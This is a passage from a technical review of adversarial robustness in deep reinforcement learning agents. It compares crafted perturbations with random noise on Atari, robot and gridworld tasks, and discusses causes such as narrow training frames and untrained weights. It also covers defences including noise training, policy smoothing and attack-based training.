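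Training can also make a model more robust to small crafted perturbations without making it more robust to noise. Ford and colleagues found this in a handwritten-digit classifier that another team had trained against crafted perturbations. They attribute the result to decision boundaries that are far from flat.

Changes that are neither random nor crafted are even harder to fit into the theory. Training CIFAR-10 classifiers on noise or on crafted perturbations made them worse at recognizing images with fog or low contrast. At the most severe loss of contrast, training on crafted perturbations cut accuracy from about 85 to 55 percent. Another classifier, trained on noise, correctly labeled 57 percent of very noisy ImageNet pictures, but only 10 percent of the same pictures after barely visible JPEG compression.

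The assumption that errors are independent is also doubtful for agents. Neighbouring frames look alike, and Kos and Song could reuse one crafted perturbation for ten frames without weakening the attack. This suggests that the harmful direction changes slowly, so a fixed noise pattern could cause the same error repeatedly. In the extreme case where the gradient never changes and the margin is three standard deviations, a noise pattern fixed within each episode would make every action wrong in about one episode out of 740 and none wrong in the others. The average would still be 2.7 wrong actions per episode.

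An attacker can also plan a sequence of errors. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* describes an attack that learns by trial and error how to lower a robot's total reward. The strongest earlier attack left the Ant robot with a score of 268, but the learned attack made it run backwards and score −872. Both attacks had the same limit at every step. The learned attack did more harm because it chose errors that worked together, which the distance to the boundary at a single step can't explain.

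The hardest result to explain is Korkmaz's finding that one direction can harm agents trained on different games. Being close to a boundary explains why each agent has a harmful direction, but not why two agents would share one. If their directions were unrelated, a perturbation computed for one agent would harm the other no more than random noise does. If the directions are shared, something in the games, the networks or the training must have aligned them. One candidate is the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues found in photographs, which are compatible with the geometric account. The features would determine the boundary's orientation, and the number of inputs would determine how much larger than an adversarial perturbation random noise has to be to cross it.

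## Whether the narrowness of Atari frames is the cause

A decision boundary close to almost every ordinary frame would explain why agents are fragile, but not why the boundary is so close. Inkawhich and colleagues suspected that the training images were the cause. Their explanation requires that Atari frames are unusually uniform, that this uniformity makes networks sensitive, and that agents that learn from more varied images are harder to disturb.

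### How narrow the frames are

The Atari 2600 has a palette of 128 colours, and its cartridges typically hold only 2 to 4 kilobytes of game code, according to *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which introduced the software that researchers widely use to run the games. At 7 bits for each of its 33,600 pixels, a screen could in principle carry 235,200 bits, about 230 times the capacity of the console's working memory.

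In practice the screens are even simpler. *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games* (2018) notes that Atari games display only a few discrete colours. *A Comparison of learning algorithms on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2014) reports that replacing the 128 colours with the 8 colours of an old television standard loses little information.

The emulator also adds no noise and draws the same game state identically every time. The games are deterministic, so the full history of play determines the next screen (*State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning*, 2015).

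There are few measurements of how much the frames vary. *Estimates for the Branching Factors of Atari Games* (Nelson, 2021) comes closest. It enumerates the first million distinct states reachable in each of 103 games. Players have between 3 and 18 actions, but in many games each state led to barely more than one new state on average. Most actions therefore lead to the same next state, at least early in those games. However, these figures count game states and don't measure how much the images differ.

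*Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates that describing Pong takes about 5 variables, Freeway 10 to 15, Breakout 15 to 25 and Space Invaders more than 40. *On the Geometry of Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Spaces* (2023) similarly argues that Seaquest frames depend on a few quantities, such as the positions of the submarine and the sharks, but it gives no number.

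A few variables can still produce images that vary along many dimensions. Two numbers describe a ball's position, but the ball lights up different pixels at each position. If it appears at 1,000 separate pixels, its images span 1,000 dimensions.

Photographs are also less varied than their pixel counts suggest. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, found that 98 of 3,072 directions account for 90 percent of the variance in CIFAR-10. None of the works on Atari gives a comparable figure. Atari frames are very plausibly narrower than photographs, but this belief is based on how the console works rather than on a measurement.

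### Weights that training never changes

A network with two inputs shows how missing variety could leave a weakness. Suppose its output is $f = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the correct output is always $x_1$, and the weights start at random values of 0.2 and 0.7. Gradient descent changes each weight by

$$\Delta w_j = -\eta\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial f}\,x_j$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $J$ is the loss. If $x_2$ is zero in every training example, $w_2$ never changes. Training moves $w_1$ to 1 and leaves $w_2$ at 0.7. The network is now perfect on its training data, but a stray value of 0.1 on the second input shifts its output by 0.07.

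A pixel that stays black throughout a game is such an input, because black has the value 0.

These leftover weights make an agent far more sensitive to an attack than to noise. Suppose 20,000 of an agent's 28,224 inputs are always zero and their weights have a typical starting size of 0.006, which is standard for 28,224 inputs. An FGSM perturbation of 0.01 on those 20,000 inputs shifts the output by about 0.95, while uniform noise with the same limit typically shifts it by about 0.005. Inkawhich and colleagues proposed that noise hurts their agents because the training data is narrow, but this mechanism would make agents nearly 200 times as sensitive to a crafted perturbation as to noise.

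Melamed and colleagues proved a version of this for networks with one hidden layer. They assume that the training data lie in a flat subspace that leaves $\ell$ of the $d$ input directions unused, and that training changes only the first layer of weights. For an input that activates $k$ of the $m$ hidden neurons, the part of the output's gradient that points out of the subspace almost certainly has a length of at least

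$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}}$$

The bound grows with the share of unused directions. If half the neurons are active and 90 percent of the directions are unused, the bound is about 0.47, so a small step in the worst unused direction changes the output by nearly half the length of the step.

A steep gradient doesn't guarantee that a small step changes the network's answer, so Melamed and colleagues also proved that such a step exists. When the data leave enough directions unused, moving along one fixed direction changes the answer for every point in the data subspace, though the distance needed varies. This result resembles Korkmaz's finding that a single direction can ruin a whole episode, but it doesn't explain why a direction would work on an agent trained on another game, since the direction comes from the network's own random starting weights.

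The proof also requires far more unused directions than an Atari network has. A network with 28,224 inputs meets this condition only if it has about 50 hidden neurons or fewer. Melamed and colleagues attribute the condition to their method of proof, and their experiments suggest that the effect extends to deeper networks.

Their theory suggests two remedies: starting with smaller weights, or penalising large weights during training (L2 regularisation) so that unused ones shrink. They tested smaller starting weights in the first layer of three-layer networks, using handwritten digits reduced to 32 dimensions and artificial data confined to 28 of 784 dimensions. An attacker then needed a larger perturbation to change the network's answer. If leftover weights make Atari agents fragile, the same remedies should help the agents tolerate both noise and crafted perturbations.

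### Why shared weights complicate the account

Atari agents differ from these examples because their first layers reuse the same weights across the screen. In a common design, the first layer has 32 filters, each covering an 8-by-8 patch of all four frames, so each filter has 256 weights. A moving ball eventually passes under every part of a filter. Training can therefore change all 256 weights, even if most of the screen is always black.

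Training controls some combinations of weights less than others. Neighbouring pixels in an Atari frame usually have the same colour, so the sum of their weights affects the output far more often than the difference does. Speckled noise makes neighbouring pixels differ, so the difference between their weights, which training controls least, affects the output more.

The fully connected layer is more likely to have weights that never change during training. The same design passes 1,568 features to 512 neurons through about 803,000 separate weights, compared with 8,192 in the first layer. If a feature is never active at some location during training, its 512 weights for that location keep their starting values. A perturbation that activates the feature there then affects the agent's choice through these untrained weights. Melamed and colleagues leave convolutional networks to future work, so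 the size of this effect is unknown.

One experiment on Atari agents gives ambiguous support. Korkmaz (2021), in *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, set each pixel to zero in turn and recorded how much value the agent lost, by its own estimate, when this changed its action. In RoadRunner, an ordinarily trained agent was most sensitive to pixels in a part of the screen that it can't visit.

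Leftover weights might produce that, but the agent could also have learned to use something displayed there. In BankHeist, one sensitive area was the fuel gauge, which matters because the player loses a life when the fuel runs out. In Freeway, the sensitive pixels were where the agent plays. The test also can't detect leftover weights on pixels that are always black, because setting those pixels to zero changes nothing.

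### Shifts, rotations and changes of brightness

Atari images are also narrow because the viewpoint and lighting never change. In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, Korkmaz tested what happens when they do. The changes were policy-independent (made without any knowledge of the policy) and included rotations of 1.4 to 5 degrees, shifts of one or two pixels, and blurring that replaced each pixel with the median of a 3-by-3 or 5-by-5 block. The agents were ordinarily trained double DQNs, and the table gives the average impact over 10 runs on a scale from 0 (no harm) to 1 (total failure).

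| Game | Carlini-Wagner attack | Rotation | Shift | Blur | Brightness and contrast | Change of perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.982 | 0.997 | 0.985 | 0.979 | 0.966 | 0.998 |
| JamesBond | 0.451 | 0.635 | 0.865 | 0.635 | 0.913 | 0.865 |
| Pong | 0.995 | 0.990 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| Riverraid | 0.928 | 0.942 | 0.935 | 0.946 | 0.951 | 0.968 |
| TimePilot | 0.567 | 0.581 | 0.623 | 0.589 | 0.663 | 0.624 |

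Each simple change did about as much harm as the attack, or more. The differences in TimePilot could easily be due to chance, and the attack's impact in JamesBond has a standard error of 0.23, so the ranking of the changes means little. The similarity in harm also depends on the settings, which Korkmaz chose separately for each game. In Korkmaz's 2022 study, the same kind of attack did much less harm in BankHeist and JamesBond.

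These results show that an agent can fail without an attacker, but they may not count as "any noise", because the changes are highly structured. A shift moves the whole picture together, so the ball and paddle stay in the same positions relative to each other and a person would barely notice. But the paddle in Pong always stays in the same column, and a network trained only on such images need not learn to recognise it two pixels away. Narrow training images explain this failure well, but they would explain it equally well if the agent tolerated random noise, which Korkmaz did not test.

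The changes are also large when measured in pixel values. Suppose an 84-by-84 frame contains one vertical edge as tall as the screen, and brightness differs by 0.7 across it. Shifting all four frames sideways by one pixel changes 336 values by 0.7 each, which gives an L2 length of 12.8. Uniform noise of that length would change each value by up to about 0.13, far more than Kos and Song's Pong agent could tolerate. Random noise with the same L2 length as Korkmaz's shifts might therefore have ruined some of these agents too.

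Some changes in brightness and contrast were even larger. In Riverraid, Korkmaz multiplied each pixel value by 2.4 and subtracted 275. If the values ran from 0 to 255 and the program replaced negative results with zero, every pixel below 115 turned black, which could erase objects the agent needs to see.

Korkmaz argues that pixel distance is the wrong measure and instead uses LPIPS, which approximates human judgements of similarity by comparing how an image-recognition network responds to two pictures. By this measure, the change of perspective in Pong (0.014) was much less visible than the attack (0.613).

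A low LPIPS score doesn't show that the direction of a shift or rotation is special. Korkmaz's 2023 definition of a high-sensitivity direction requires only that the change be small by LPIPS and the loss of reward large. It no longer requires that a random change of the same length be harmless. Adding random noise with the same LPIPS score, and separately with the same L2 length, would show whether these agents are especially sensitive to shifts and rotations or to any change of that size.

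### Training on more varied images

The most direct test of the 2019 explanation would be to train agents on more varied images and see whether they become less sensitive. Variety does affect what agents learn. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes agents that trained on the same sequence of levels every time, roughly as Atari agents do. They became competent on the first several levels, but almost nothing they had learned carried over when the researchers chose the levels at random.

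In *Natural Environment Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wu and Pineau (2018) built almost exactly the Atari environment that the test needs. They replaced the black background of 16 games with video of driving cars, or in some games with Gaussian noise that changed every frame. They then trained DQN, PPO, A2C and ACKTR agents on the altered games.

In the four games tested with all three backgrounds, agents learned best with black, worse with noise and worst with video. In Amidar, PPO and ACKTR agents did almost as well with noise as with black but far worse with video. In BeamRider, no algorithm learned a good policy with noise or video.

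These scores measure how hard it is to learn from varied images, not how robust the trained agents are. Zhang, Wu and Pineau did not add noise or crafted perturbations to the observations of trained agents. Such a test would also need to compare agents that play about equally well, because a score that is already poor can't fall much further.

*Network Randomization* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2019) tested FGSM attacks on agents trained with different amounts of variety in CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent runs and jumps to reach a coin. For a PPO agent trained on one level, FGSM with a limit of 0.01 cut the success rate from 100 to 61.5 percent. For a PPO agent trained on 500 levels with varied backgrounds and characters, it cut the rate from 96.2 to 77.4 percent, a relative loss about half as large.

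Lee and colleagues also trained agents on observations passed through a randomly weighted filter, which they replaced at every round of training to vary colours and textures. This reduced the loss from 38.5 to 12.0 percent on the single level, but only from 19.5 to 15.3 percent on the 500 levels. Adding variety seems to help most when the training observations had little to begin with.

Part of the benefit could come from these agents averaging their decisions over 10 randomly filtered copies of each observation, which may make a single-step attack less accurate. In a more realistic three-dimensional maze, the random filters barely helped. FGSM cut the score by 53.6 percent without them and 50.0 percent with them.

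*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* allows a wider comparison. It tests ordinary DQN and A3C agents, each trained on a single Atari game, and ordinary PPO agents trained on 200 levels of a game from ProcGen, a collection of games with program-generated levels. The table shows the share of its clean score that each agent kept under a 10-step PGD attack. The ProcGen figures are for the training levels.

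| Agent and game | Training images | Limit 1/255 | Limit 3/255 | Limit 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, BankHeist | one Atari game | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| DQN, RoadRunner | one Atari game | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| A3C, BankHeist | one Atari game | 99% | 48% | 10% |
| A3C, RoadRunner | one Atari game | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| PPO, FruitBot | 200 levels | 85% | 52% | 29% |
| PPO, CoinRun | 200 levels | 77% | 50% | 40% |
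| PPO, Jumper | 200 levels | 76% | 52% | 39% |

The A3C agents trained on the same narrow images as the DQN agents, but at the smallest limit they kept more of their scores than any of the PPO agents. Something other than the images must explain the gap between A3C and DQN, so comparing only the DQN and PPO agents could overstate the effect of variety. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* suggests two reasons for the gap: the A3C network has max-pooling layers, which keep only the strongest response in each small area and so ignore many small changes, and its training involves more random actions, which may teach the agent to recover from mistakes.

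Random noise also affects agents differently on the same images, as it did with the DQN and A2C agents that played BeamRider. So narrow frames don't make fragility inevitable, though they may make it possible.

A narrow environment can even protect an agent by making the screen unnecessary. Zhang, Wu and Pineau found that PPO and A2C agents learned to control simulated robots just as well when pure noise replaced the images, so these agents must have been ignoring what they saw. No change to the observation can harm such an agent. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that a Freeway player who only holds the joystick up earns about 65 percent of the best possible score.

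None of the attacks on agents trained on varied images included random noise, so they can't show whether sensitivity to noise and sensitivity to crafted perturbations fall together. *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (2024) suggests that they might not, although it concerns physical pushes on four-legged robots instead of images. A controller trained under varied physical conditions could survive stronger pushes than one trained without that variety, but it still fell when a second program learned to time and direct pushes of up to 100 newtons. The paper suggests that random variation rarely produces the most dangerous sequences of pushes.

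### The counterexample from photographs

The main objection to treating narrow frames as the whole explanation is that varied images do not prevent the weakness in image classifiers. Classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs still fail under tiny crafted perturbations, even though those photographs have the variety that Inkawhich and colleagues found missing from Atari.

One reply is that photographs are narrow too, since the CIFAR-10 measurement shows that they fill only a small part of the space of possible images. Leftover weights could therefore also affect classifiers. This keeps the proposed mechanism plausible but weakens the claim about Atari, because if photographs are narrow enough to leave a network open to attack, the weakness in Atari agents needs no special explanation based on game graphics.

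Atari's uniformity could still make the problem worse. Sun and colleagues found a Pong agent much easier to attack than a CIFAR-10 classifier. Narrow data could explain this, but their own explanation, that the margins between actions in Pong are small, fits the result equally well.

Narrowness is a more promising explanation for failures under random noise, since a classifier trained on photographs has already seen some grain. Crafted perturbations can also exploit patterns that the training images do contain, such as non-robust features, which more variety would not necessarily remove. Experiments by Melamed and colleagues support this distinction. Smaller initial weights protected their networks against perturbations that left the data subspace, but had almost no effect on attacks within it.

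## Whether training on noise removes the weakness to crafted perturbations

Adding random noise to the training frames is a simple way to vary Atari images, and it directly tests the question from 2019. If crafted perturbations harmed agents only because they are noise, an agent that learned to play despite noise of a given size should also withstand crafted perturbations of that size.

### Attacks on noise-hardened agents

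Inkawhich and colleagues came close to running this test when they attacked their noise-hardened DQN and PPO agents. In their scenario, the attacker can watch the agent but can't inspect its network or play the game, so they computed the perturbations on three substitute networks. The "imitator" learned to predict the agent's next action, the "assessor" its future reward, and the "psychic" only the next frame. For comparison, they used a surrogate, a second agent trained on the same game.

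They perturbed every observation, tried five perturbation sizes per game and averaged the scores over 10 episodes. The perturbations significantly lowered the hardened agents' scores, which the paper reports only in graphs. The imitator's perturbations did about as much damage as the surrogate's in all four games. The assessor's generally had to be larger to do the same damage. The psychic's usually did less damage, except in Breakout, where they did about as much as the surrogate's.

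Training on noise therefore did not remove the weakness, which is evidence against the idea that any noise at all makes agents fail. Attacks with the same size limits also did more damage when the substitute's task was closer to the agent's own. This ranking is further evidence against that idea, much as it was for Huang and colleagues.

The experiment still lacks a control, because Inkawhich and colleagues did not show the hardened agents' scores under random noise next to their scores under attack. They also did not state the size of the training noise. If some attacks were larger than that noise, part of the damage could come from the attacks' size.

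The psychic's perturbations are also weaker evidence for crafting than they seem. As the "correct" answer for FGSM, the team used the psychic's own prediction plus a small constant $c$, because without the constant the loss would be zero. If $f_i(x)$ is the predicted brightness of pixel $i$ and the loss is the squared error, the gradient is

$$\nabla_x J = -2c\sum_i \nabla_x f_i(x)$$

When $c$ is positive, the attack changes the observation in whatever way most darkens the predicted frame overall. For a network that mostly copies the latest frame, this would be close to darkening that frame uniformly, which anyone could do without studying the agent. In Pong, the psychic's actual perturbations stood out around the ball and paddles, but they were less concentrated there than the other substitutes' perturbations. The imitator's attacks are better evidence because they target the agent's choice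 of action.

The hardened agents were probably more fragile than these attacks showed. Attacks that took several gradient steps did no better than those that took one, and Inkawhich and colleagues suspect that the extra steps fitted the perturbation too closely to the substitute. An attacker with access to the agent's own network would not have that problem.

### Retraining on stronger noise

Kos and Song had reported a more encouraging result in 2017. They continued training their Pong agent with random noise of up to 0.05 or 0.1 added to every frame. Once it played well again, they froze its weights and attacked it with FGSM at 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01. With enough noise in the retraining, the agent resisted some of these attacks, although it had never trained on a crafted perturbation. They call the results preliminary, suggest that retraining on FGSM perturbations may work better, and warn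 that slower, more thorough attacks might still succeed.

The geometric account predicts roughly this much protection. With its ratio of 58 for a 42-by-42 frame, noise of 0.1 should typically move the margin as far as FGSM at 0.0017. If retraining made each agent's margins three times as large as the typical shift from its training noise, the agent trained on noise of 0.1 should resist FGSM up to about 0.005, and the one trained on 0.05 up to about 0.0026. Both should resist an attack of 0.001 and fail at 0.01.

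Kos and Song mapped the agent's actions around one frame again after retraining it on either noise of 0.1 or FGSM perturbations. In both cases, the regions where it chose each action looked no smoother and seemed even more fragmented. One frame is little evidence, but an agent can score better without smoother boundaries. Noise during training causes wrong moves, so the agent also practices recovering from them, which would help under any attack.

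Lee and colleagues used a different kind of disturbance, random filters. Each filter applies the same random weights to every 3-by-3 patch of the image, so it mostly preserves the layout of the scene. They left the image unfiltered 10 percent of the time and added a term to the loss that penalised differences between the network's internal responses to the filtered and original images.

Training with the filters reduced the damage from FGSM in CoinRun but barely did so in the three-dimensional maze, even though it greatly helped agents there cope with unfamiliar scenery. With new wall and floor styles, agents trained without the filters scored 55 and agents trained with them scored 358, close to the 368 they scored in the familiar maze. The tiny perturbations crafted by FGSM still halved the score of the agents trained with filters.

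### Why noise training misses the worst direction

Training on noise reduces the average loss over many random perturbations, and a single bad direction contributes very little to that average. Suppose the loss is at a minimum at the true observation and rises along each of $d$ perpendicular directions with curvature $\lambda_i$. For small perturbations, Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ and a worst-case perturbation of length $\rho$ add

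$$\text{average under noise} = \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\lambda_i \qquad\qquad \text{worst case} = \frac{\rho^2}{2}\,\lambda_{\max}$$

Suppose an Atari agent's loss has a curvature of 1,000 along one input direction and 1 along each of the other 28,223, for a total of 29,223. Reducing the largest curvature to 1 would make the worst-case increase in loss 1,000 times smaller, but it would reduce the average increase under noise by only 3.4 percent. Training on noise therefore pushes the network only weakly to flatten that direction.

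Training on noise can still widen the agent's margins. If the agent changes its action only when the noise shifts the margin by more than three standard deviations, a flat decision boundary must be at least $3\sigma$ away, where $\sigma$ is the noise's standard deviation. For $\sigma = 0.01$, that distance is 0.03.

Inkawhich and colleagues illustrated an L2 perturbation of length 2.4, 80 times that distance. Tolerance of noise would imply safety at 2.4 only if $\sigma$ were 0.8 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, and no one could see the game through that much noise. Their hardened agents unsurprisingly remained vulnerable.

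### Turning noise tolerance into a guarantee

Noise can give a provable defence if the agent also adds it while playing. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, defined a smoothed policy, which adds fresh Gaussian noise to each observation before choosing an action:

$$\bar\pi(s_t) = \pi(s_t + \Delta_t), \qquad \Delta_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

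A small crafted change to an already noisy observation only slightly alters the probability of each possible input, so it can only slightly alter the probability of each outcome. Let $p$ be the share of games in which the smoothed agent reaches a given score without an attack, and let $B$ be the L2 length of all the attacker's changes over the whole game. Then the share under attack is at least

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{B}{\sigma}\right)$$

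where $\Phi$ is again the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Suppose an agent wins 95 percent of its games with $\sigma = 0.05$, and the attacker's total budget is also 0.05. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.95) = 1.645$, the agent must still win at least $\Phi(0.645)$, or 74 percent, whatever the attacker does within that budget. Repeating the calculation for every possible score gives a lower bound on the average score.

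Researchers have to estimate $p$ by playing games. If the agent wins 950 of 1,000, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound, puts the true rate above 90 percent with 99 percent confidence. The guaranteed share under attack then falls to 61 percent.

The guarantee is also much weaker than it looks, because the budget covers the whole game. A budget of 0.05 spread evenly over 2,000 Atari observations allows a change of about 0.000007 to each pixel value. An FGSM attack that changes each pixel value by 0.001 in every observation has a total length of about 7.5, or 150 times $\sigma$. At that length, the guaranteed share of wins is practically zero. The agent might win much more often than that, because the bound has to hold for the worst possible game and attacker. The proof by Kumar and colleagues reduces every attack to one that puts its whole budget into a single number in the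 first observation.

Later methods calculate such guarantees differently. *CROP* (2021) smooths either whole games or individual states. Smoothing whole games bounds the average score or a chosen percentile. To smooth a state, it averages the Q-values over noisy copies of that state, and the best action's lead over the second best then determines how large a perturbation must be to change the agent's choice. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) solves an optimisation problem to find a lower bound on the average score directly.

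Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, looked for ways to train agents that earn better guarantees. They trained agents to avoid risk by maximising

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta R}\big] \approx \mathbb{E}[R] + \frac{\beta}{2}\mathrm{Var}[R], \qquad \beta < 0$$

where $R$ is the total reward, so an agent loses credit for inconsistent results. Moderate risk aversion generally raised the guaranteed score, especially against larger perturbations, but too much made agents overcautious and lowered it again. A likely reason for the gain is that the bound assumes an attacker will make the agent's worst games more common, which costs less if those games aren't so bad.

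These guarantees imply that tolerance of noise and tolerance of crafted perturbations are at least partly related. A smoothed agent that plays well under noise must also withstand crafted perturbations, but only those with a total length of up to about $\sigma$. The noise in an Atari observation is about 168 times as long, so the direction of a perturbation still matters a great deal. The guarantees also don't apply to the noise-hardened agents from 2019 unless those agents keep adding noise during play.

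### From attacks back to noise

An agent that resisted every perturbation within a limit would also resist random noise within that limit. Real training never covers every perturbation, so whether the resistance it produces extends to random noise needs testing. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually complete set of scores for simulated robots under uniform noise and several attacks, all at the same L-infinity limit.

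Their defence, called VALT, connects noise training with attack training. During training, an adversary replaces the true state $s$ with a nearby false one $\tilde s$, which it draws with probability

$$\nu(\tilde s \mid s) = \frac{p(\tilde s \mid s)\, e^{-V(s,\tilde s)/\alpha}}{Z}$$

Here $p$ is uniform random noise, $V(s, \tilde s)$ is the agent's expected future reward if it acts on the false observation, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add to 1. When $\alpha$ is very large, the adversary just adds random noise. As $\alpha$ shrinks, the adversary increasingly picks the most harmful observations. This version is called VALT-SOFT. A second version, VALT-EPS, mixes uniform noise with a crafted worst case.

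The table compares these agents with ordinary PPO agents and with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that learns from stored experience and encourages varied actions. Robust-SAC adds a penalty for changing the action when the observation changes slightly. The limit is 0.15 for both robots. Each score is an average over 20 episodes, and the attack column gives the lowest score under any attack.

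| Robot | Agent | Clean score | Random noise | Lost to noise | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | PPO | 5,917 | 5,674 | 4% | −128 |
| HalfCheetah | SAC | 10,985 | 6,411 | 42% | −51 |
| HalfCheetah | Robust-SAC | 6,350 | 6,127 | 4% | 2,026 |
| HalfCheetah | VALT-EPS | 6,027 | 5,900 | 2% | 4,647 |
| HalfCheetah | VALT-SOFT | 5,881 | 5,798 | 1% | 3,584 |
| Ant | PPO | 5,628 | 5,586 | 1% | −404 |
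| Ant | SAC | 6,583 | 996 | 85% | −1,953 |
| Ant | Robust-SAC | 6,790 | 6,117 | 10% | 68 |
| Ant | VALT-EPS | 6,332 | 5,129 | 19% | 1,487 |
| Ant | VALT-SOFT | 6,719 | 6,552 | 2% | 2,757 |

The ordinary PPO agents tolerated noise almost perfectly but failed completely under attack, so tolerating noise did not protect them from crafted perturbations. Resistance to attacks carried over to noise much better, with the three defences losing at most 4 percent of their score to noise on HalfCheetah. VALT-EPS lost more on Ant, but its scores varied so much between episodes that its true loss could be much smaller.

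Noise alone can greatly harm ordinary SAC agents. Among the PPO agents compared earlier, those with more inputs generally lost less to noise, but the SAC agent on Ant, which has 111 inputs, lost 85 percent of its score. The number of inputs is therefore a poor guide to how well agents cope with noise unless they were trained with the same method.

*Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports one case in which robustness carried over poorly. The agents had to turn left across oncoming traffic in a simulator. DARRL, an existing defence, trains an agent against attacks that try to cause a collision one step at a time. IGCARL, the paper's own method, trains against an adversary that learns to plan over many steps. With attacks limited to 0.05, DARRL completed 68 percent of its turns and IGCARL 87 percent, while an ordinary PPO agent completed 1 percent.

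Fan and colleagues then added random noise of size 0.05 and measured how much each agent changed its acceleration. IGCARL's changes never exceeded 0.15, but a few of DARRL's exceeded 0.2. They concluded that DARRL's robustness "does not generalize well to random perturbations".

This is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. The allowed accelerations run from −7.6 to 7.6 metres per second squared, so if the changes are in the same units, 0.2 is about 1 percent of the range. The team did not count collisions under noise, and they acknowledge that these changes might not have serious consequences. The noise may also have been much smaller than the attack. They drew it from a sphere of radius 0.05, and if that radius is an L2 length, an attack that moves all 20 inputs by 0.05 is more than four times as large.

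Both defences did better under attack when the perturbation limit was 0.05 than when it was 0.03. This is odd, because an attacker with the higher limit can still use any perturbation allowed under the lower one. The learned adversary evidently did not find the worst case every time.

### From attacks to changes of brightness

Resistance to attacks carries over much less reliably to policy-independent changes that move the observation outside the limit used in training. In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, Korkmaz tested two defences for Atari agents. SA-DDQN penalises the agent if any perturbation within a set limit could bring another action's Q-value too close to the preferred action's. RADIAL calculates the range of Q-values each action could have under such a perturbation, and penalises overlap between the ranges. Unlike noise training,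 both methods directly target the worst case.

When Korkmaz added between 3.1 and 20 to every pixel value, an agent trained against attacks lost almost all of its performance, while an ordinary agent was barely affected. If pixel values ran from 0 to 255, these shifts are about 0.012 to 0.078 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ordinary agents also did better than agents trained against attacks across a wide range of rotations, contrast changes and compression artefacts.

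A second comparison used the stronger settings that had already ruined ordinary agents' performance, so it could hardly show the defended agents doing worse than ordinary ones. The table gives the impact of each change.

| Change | BankHeist, SA-DDQN | BankHeist, RADIAL | BankHeist, ordinary | Pong, SA-DDQN | Pong, RADIAL | Pong, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.881 | 0.959 | 0.971 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
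| Compression artefacts | 0.960 | 1.000 | 0.984 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.962 |
| Blur | 0.003 | 0.985 | 0.983 | 0.805 | 0.901 | 1.000 |
| Rotation | 1.000 | 0.992 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Shift | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.989 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Nearly every agent failed nearly every test. The clear exception was the SA-DDQN agent in BankHeist, which was almost unaffected by a blur that ruined the other two agents' performance. So Korkmaz is right that training against attacks can make an agent more fragile in some ways, but the defended agents weren't worse on every test.

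Korkmaz attributes the trade-off to the scale of the image patterns that each change affects. Crafted perturbations mostly add fine detail, whereas a change in brightness alters the broad pattern of the image. An agent that learns to ignore fine detail may rely more on broad patterns and so be more sensitive to brightness. This would also explain why SA-DDQN withstood blurring, which removes fine detail, but not why RADIAL failed the same test in BankHeist.

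Training on random noise could have the same drawback, since pixel-by-pixel noise also adds fine detail. Like the noise-trained image classifiers that did worse with fog and low contrast, an Atari agent trained on noise might handle speckle but fail when the screen gets brighter.

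## Whether agents also fail on inputs that resemble their training data

Even one agent that fails on observations from within its training distribution would show that leaving that distribution is not the only cause of failure. But an attack can present individually familiar observations in an order that never occurs in ordinary play. It can also show the agent a familiar observation that doesn't match the environment's actual state.

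### A gridworld agent that never arrives

The simplest case is the gridworld from *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a target square, which ends the game, and −1 each time it enters a trap. It uses a table that lists the best move for each square instead of a neural network. Without an attacker, it easily reaches the target.

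The attacker can make the agent observe one of the four adjacent squares instead of its true one. The team found the most harmful false observations by training the attacker on the agent's reward with the sign reversed. This attacker makes the agent walk into a trap repeatedly. The paper gives the agent's total reward as minus infinity, which is the total without discounting. With the discount factor of 0.9 that both the agent and the attacker used, the total could not fall below −10.

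The team did not test random reports, but a smaller grid without traps allows a comparison by hand. Suppose the agent stands just left of the target, and its table prefers vertical moves when a vertical and a sideways move are equally good. The attacker reports the square above the agent, where the table's move is down, so the agent steps down. The attacker then reports the square to the agent's right, directly below the target, where the table's move is up, so the agent returns to where it started. The attacker can repeat these two reports forever.

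If the attacker reports a random neighbouring square, excluding the target because the game ends there, the agent reaches the target after 3.7 moves on average instead of one. In the starting square, one of the three possible reports sends the agent right, into the target, and the other two send it up or down. From there, each report either returns it to the starting square or moves it directly above or below the target, where every possible report sends it into the target.

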